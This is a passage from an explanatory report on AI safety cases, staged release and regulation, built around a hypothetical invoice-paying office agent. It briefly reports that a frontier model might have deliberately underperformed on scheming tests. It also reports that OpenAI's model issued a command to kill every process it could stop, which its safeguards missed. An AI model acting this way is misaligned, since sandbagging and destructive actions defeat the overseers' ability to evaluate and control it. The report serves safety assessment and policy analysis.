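| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | Not available, since an agent that can pay invoices can pay the wrong account |
| Control | The system cannot cause the harm while certain safeguards work | The payment tool enforces the daily cap |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves well | Harmful actions were very rare in tests and in use |
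| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The developer would first have to show that the adviser was credible |

A safety case of this kind covers a limited period, which Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window. When the window ends, the developer has to make the case again. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep checking the case and withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates it.

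*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) develops this idea by linking the claims in a safety case to measurements, so that the developer learns when a claim needs revision. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, similarly uses "safety performance indicators", each of which has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim (*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, 2026). If a measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

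Developers' published commitments can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

The most serious objection to safety cases is that several lines of evidence may depend on the same hidden assumption. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and an understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that it lacked both, and lacking either would be enough to rule out the harm.

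Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found that it did not rule out the possibility that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests. If it had, both lines of evidence could fail together. If each line independently has a 10% chance of failing, both will fail 1% of the time. If both also depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is about 6%.

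The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, although nobody had hidden anything. This is a good objection to the general claim that severe harm needs stealth, but it concerns accidents, and Google DeepMind's case appears to cover only harm from scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release, and they praised it for publishing the argument and the tests.

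In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that safety cases for advanced AI are mostly attempts to justify a finished system at release. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and its tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. A safety case that developers write at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves decisions they had already made.

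The office agent's developer would face a further difficulty if it used another company's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the developer can't be sure that its safety case still describes the system in use. A safety case for the model itself would help, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that the leading AI companies do not currently give customers such safety cases.

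### A safety case for the office agent

The developer might claim that, for the next 90 days, in offices like those in its pilot, fewer than one task in 100,000 will end in a harmful action, and no company will lose more than £5,000 a day through the agent's payments. The table shows what could support each part of the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only accounts in the supplier records, up to the daily cap | Tests of the payment tool, including attempts to get round it | A new way to pay, or permission for the agent to edit the records |
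| Harmful actions are very rare in tasks like past ones | 300,000 clean replays of real tasks, and a measurement of how many harmful actions the grader misses | A new model, tool or set of instructions, or a worse grader |
| The agent behaves the same way outside tests | A comparison of the replays with real tasks from the pilot | More harm in real tasks than in replays |
| Future tasks will resemble past ones | Records from the pilot, and checks for new kinds of task | A new type of customer or a new kind of fraud |
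| People will notice a rise in harm and stop the agent | Daily review of 2,000 random tasks, and practice shutdowns | Missing logs, overworked reviewers or a failed shutdown |

The daily cap limits the damage if the claims about behaviour are wrong. By the earlier drift-test calculation, reviewers would typically need about 25 days to detect that the harm rate had risen to one in 10,000. One company could lose up to £125,000 in that time. If that is too much, the developer can lower the cap and send more payments to clerks, or have people review more tasks.

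The claims share at least one assumption, that the grader can recognize harm. If the same AI grader judged the replays and the real tasks, it could miss the same kind of harm in both, and the two sets of results would still agree. People therefore need to judge some tasks without the grader. They also need to check evidence outside the logs, such as whether the toner on an invoice arrived.

For each assumption, the developer should decide in advance what would count as a warning and what to do about it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends specifying the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person with authority to resolve the problem. The office agent's developer might count how many suppliers change their bank details each day. If the number doubled, then within an hour the payment tool would hold all payments to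 changed accounts, and only the customer's finance manager could release them.

If the developer added the file-sharing tool on day 30, the evidence about the payment cap would still hold, but the claim about harmful actions would no longer be supported. The developer would have to switch the tool off or test the new version before relying on the case again. A high score elsewhere could not make up for the missing evidence. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, applies this principle in a scoring system for agents that blocks release if any required evidence is missing, whatever the overall score. The principle does not depend on the system's reported success, which needs independent confirmation because Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the system.

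### Releasing gradually

The safety case needs evidence from real offices, which the developer can get only by letting the agent work in some of them. OpenAI argues that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers should begin with limited, monitored access and be able to pause or withdraw a system. They can then use what they learn to improve its tests and safeguards before more people get access. Staged release also limits the harm a fault can do before anyone measures it.

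OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this argument, since the company found serious problems while only its own staff were using the model. It also shows that judgements about severity can depend on luck. One of the actions that OpenAI's new safeguards missed in replays was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The company classed this action as low-severity, and the command timed out before it took effect.

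Critics can object that the public bears the risk of such experiments while the company decides when to run them. The office agent's customers may agree to take part in a pilot, but their suppliers have not agreed. Being able to roll back the system only partly answers this objection, because a rollback stops further harm but can't recall a confidential message or the method that OpenAI's model posted in public.

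OpenAI could fairly reply that any release exposes the public to some risk, and that a gradual one exposes fewer people at first. Withholding a system until it had passed more tests, and then releasing it to everybody, might do more harm. The objection is stronger against releasing a system with too little evidence than against releasing one in stages. The office agent's developer could largely answer the objection by telling suppliers about the pilot and repaying any money that went to the wrong account, but no such arrangement is possible for people who die because of a system's mistake.

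### Waiting, or not releasing at all

Aviation regulators require worse outcomes to be less likely, and Clymer and colleagues recommend the same for AI. The acceptable probability of the worst outcomes may be too low to confirm through any practical amount of use. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on a record of disaster-free use would need 30 years at the same level of use to show that the chance of a disaster in the next year was below 10%, and 300 years to show that it was below 1%.

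In that situation, the developer needs strong evidence of another kind, such as a limit that makes the disaster impossible. If it has none, it should not release the system for that use. This is much narrower than banning the model. For example, a hospital could let an agent draft letters without giving it any access to ventilator controls.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to AI development as a whole. It says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. It therefore supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", so that safety and security research has time to keep up with what models can do.

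Waiting, however, produces evidence only if researchers use the time well, and some of the evidence they need can come only from systems in use. Delay also harms people if the system would have prevented more harm than it caused. An agreement that some developers ignored might put the least careful ones ahead, which is presumably why Anthropic wants coordination and verification. Pacing has one advantage over withholding a finished model, because the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can harm outsiders without being released.

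OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are less opposed than they sound. OpenAI paused access to its model when it found problems, and Anthropic also learns from models in use. The choice between learning from use and waiting depends mainly on whether people could recover from the failures. It would be tolerable to discover a fault through a misdirected payment of £200, but not through an attack on a power grid.

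### What the law requires before and after release

Regulators already have some of the work of showing that a system is safe done before release and some after, though the split varies by product.

| Product | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the EU, once all the duties apply | The provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements | The provider must monitor the system throughout its life and report serious incidents |
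| Medical AI in the US with an approved change plan | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the device and the plan | The manufacturer can make the planned changes if they pass the agreed tests |
| Automated cars in the US | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, which do not include a test of its driving software | Companies must report certain crashes, and the road safety agency NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |

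The EU's monitoring duty applies to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must set up monitoring that actively collects and analyses data on how their products perform, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The article's text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 72*, requires the data to let the provider evaluate whether the product continues to comply with the Act, so passing a test before release is not enough under this law.

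An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that other EU safety laws cover. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties for some of those products as applying from 2 August 2026. Both sources may be formally right, because the monitoring duty is in a separate chapter of the Act. In practice, a provider can't do much to monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet.

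The amendment may also make the duty more flexible. The original proposal would have removed the requirement for a standard monitoring plan, according to the Council of the EU. A document on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange information, lists planned guidelines on monitoring and on "substantial modification", the kind of change that requires a new assessment. Agents' tools and models change often, so the definition of "substantial modification" could matter more for them than the wording of the monitoring duty.

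The FDA deals with change more directly. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what their risks are. For example, it might plan to retrain a model that reads retina photographs so that it works with a new type of camera. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again. The plan resembles a safety case that states in advance which changes would leave it valid. It cannot cover unplanned changes, such as a shift in the patients a hospital treats.

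So hospitals still need to monitor medical AI in use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a service called ACR Assess-AI, which tracks the performance of imaging AI at many healthcare facilities. When performance falls or results disagree, clinical administrators can review the cases. Such a service could reveal a problem that a single hospital has too few patients to notice.

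For automated cars, American regulators rely more heavily on evidence from the road. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses without crashing, so crash reports alone would not have revealed the fault. An indicator like those in UL 4600 could have. If Waymo's safety case had claimed that its cars always wait for stopped school buses, with a threshold of zero violations, the first violation would have disproved the claim.

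The most advanced general-purpose models face lighter federal rules in the United States. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a framework for the government to test them, but participation is voluntary.

Most of these duties would probably not apply to the office agent. Paying invoices is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the agent is neither a medical device nor a car. A customer that wanted a monitoring plan, notice of model updates or a right to suspend the agent would have to put them in its contract with the developer. Suppliers have no such contract, although their money is also at risk.
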